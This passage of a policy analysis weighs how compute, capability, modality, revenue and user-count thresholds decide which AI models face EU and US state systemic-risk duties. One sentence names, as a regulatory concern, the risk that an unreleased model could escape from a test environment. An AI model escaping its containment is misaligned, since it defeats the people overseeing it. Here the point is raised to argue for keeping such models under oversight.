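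A mediocre average score can also hide one dangerous skill. Another external study for the Joint Research Centre proposes supplementing the general capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test for particular risks such as cyber offence and which it describes as still in development. If the duties applied only to models that reached the set score on both kinds of test, more low-risk models would be exempt, but so would a model that was mediocre overall and unusually good at hacking. It would be safer to apply the duties to any model that reached the set score on either.

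### Excluding models by modality

A rule-maker could exempt models that do not produce text or code. On Epoch AI's list, this would exempt only Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and their providers would not have to make an uncertain argument about which models the Commission should compare theirs with.

The exemption would also remove the duty to assess manipulation, the risk on which video generators have the weakest case for being excused. The exemption would become less useful as general models learn to make video. A developer could also qualify by disabling a model's text output while keeping most of its underlying abilities.

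This remedy is more problematic for biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate the protein model ESM3 despite its low training compute, and treats its specific types of input and output as a reason to do so. ESM3 is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, but a broad exemption for models that do not write text would prevent the Commission from designating even a more general successor.

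A narrower change would keep video generators in the top tier but require their developers to assess only manipulation and the other harms that realistic footage can cause. This would remove most of the wasted work and keep the most important assessment. Another option is a separate, higher compute threshold for video, because models of different modalities use very different amounts of compute.

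### Revenue conditions and rules for companies

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. This reduces the burden of over-inclusion on the companies least able to bear it, but a developer's revenue doesn't indicate whether its model is low-risk.

A revenue condition could include large companies with weaker models and miss small companies with excellent ones, and Epoch AI's list has examples of both. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, would meet any revenue condition, although its Metabrain model took only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was never among the leading models. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size thresholds for this reason. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and note that such thresholds can also catch large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI.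 Revenue conditions make sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, provided that small developers keep some duties.

Company-based regulation would go further and classify developers instead of individual models. American banking law does this by giving extra scrutiny to banks with more than a set amount of assets. An AI regulator could use a measure such as a company's yearly spending on compute for research and training. Companies above the cutoff would have to show that they manage risk well across all their work, including unreleased models and experiments, but would no longer have to argue about the status of each model.

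Regulating companies according to their spending would fill one of the largest gaps in the EU's rules, since it would cover a laboratory's internal models before any release. It would also exempt a company whose only large model was a recommender or an old chatbot. Low-risk models from the leading laboratories would remain within the rule, but one company-wide framework would cover them at little extra cost. The main danger is that a newcomer could build a strong model while spending too little to fall under the rule, perhaps by further training someone else's published model. The rule would therefore need a model-based threshold as well. California already combines the two approaches, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training one large enough model.

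### Counting users

The AI Act also treats a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes that providers above a minimum size report monthly user numbers for their apps and programming interfaces. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while models that reach millions could face extra oversight.

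Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with bias. A chatbot that consistently leans towards one political view, repeats stereotypes about women or gives misleading answers about climate change may have a small effect on each user but a large effect on society. They point out that a model need not be advanced to do this. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already, but that a model's reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

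Adding a user threshold as an extra trigger would put more models in the top tier, many of them far from the frontier. It could reduce over-inclusion only if a model had to exceed both the user threshold and a compute threshold. That rule would exempt little-used models such as Pangu Ultra, but it would also exempt a powerful unreleased model, which has no users and may still be stolen or escape from a test environment. Developers who publish their models' weights often cannot count their users.

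There is also a legal difficulty, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias in an ordinary chatbot is not. Röttger and colleagues rely on the parts of the Act that mention reach. If the compute threshold were raised, reach would work better as a reason to examine a popular model below it than as a reason to exempt an unpopular model above it.

### Designation as a backstop

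Erben and colleagues argue that a compute threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. This is the best argument for raising the EU's threshold. In the mid-2025 exercise, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed three strong models, but the Commission could have designated them individually, whereas at 10^25 the providers of all 19 lagging models could have filed rebuttals.

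However, fewer cases would not necessarily mean less work for the Commission. In a rebuttal the provider has to produce the evidence, but in a designation the Commission has to build the case. Designation may also start late, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission before training, and its duties for a designated model begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. The model may have been on the market for months by then.

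Raising the threshold would be safer if providers of models between the old and new thresholds still had to notify the Commission and submit their test scores. The two American states have less room to raise their thresholds because neither has an equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

### How much over-inclusion costs

Some over-inclusion is acceptable if the duties are light. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the information a transparency rule would require, so sharing it adds little burden, and that incident reporting burdens a company only when an incident happens. A regulator that hears about harmless models also has a better basis for judging the dangerous ones. On this view, a rule-maker should lighten the duties for less risky models and leave the threshold low. Kumar and Manning describe two options for governments,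 which can either combine this approach with hiring more regulators or exclude some models.

The argument for excluding models is that expert evaluators are scarce. If Kumar and Manning's central forecast of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 is right, the 36 people whom Stan counted in the EU's evaluation unit would have about two models each, although some of those models are old or not for sale in Europe. The AI Office planned to spend about €9.08 million on outside contractors to help it assess risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Divided equally, that would be about €118,000 per model for all 77, or about €605,000 per model for only the 15 most advanced.

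The two arguments concern different duties. Notification, test scores and incident reports cost little and need few officials, while full risk assessments and contested classifications need many. The EU could therefore keep the light duties at 10^25 and require the full assessment only above a higher threshold, reviewed twice a year. Models above the higher threshold that did poorly on a capability test would be exempt from the full assessment, and the Commission could designate strong models below the threshold as needing one. Providers with only light duties would have little reason to file rebuttals, and having fewer to review would save the Commission more time than any change to the rebuttal procedure.

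The lower tier should include weight protection, even though it is one of the more expensive duties. A regulator can designate a model later if it turns out to be stronger than expected, but cannot recall stolen weights.
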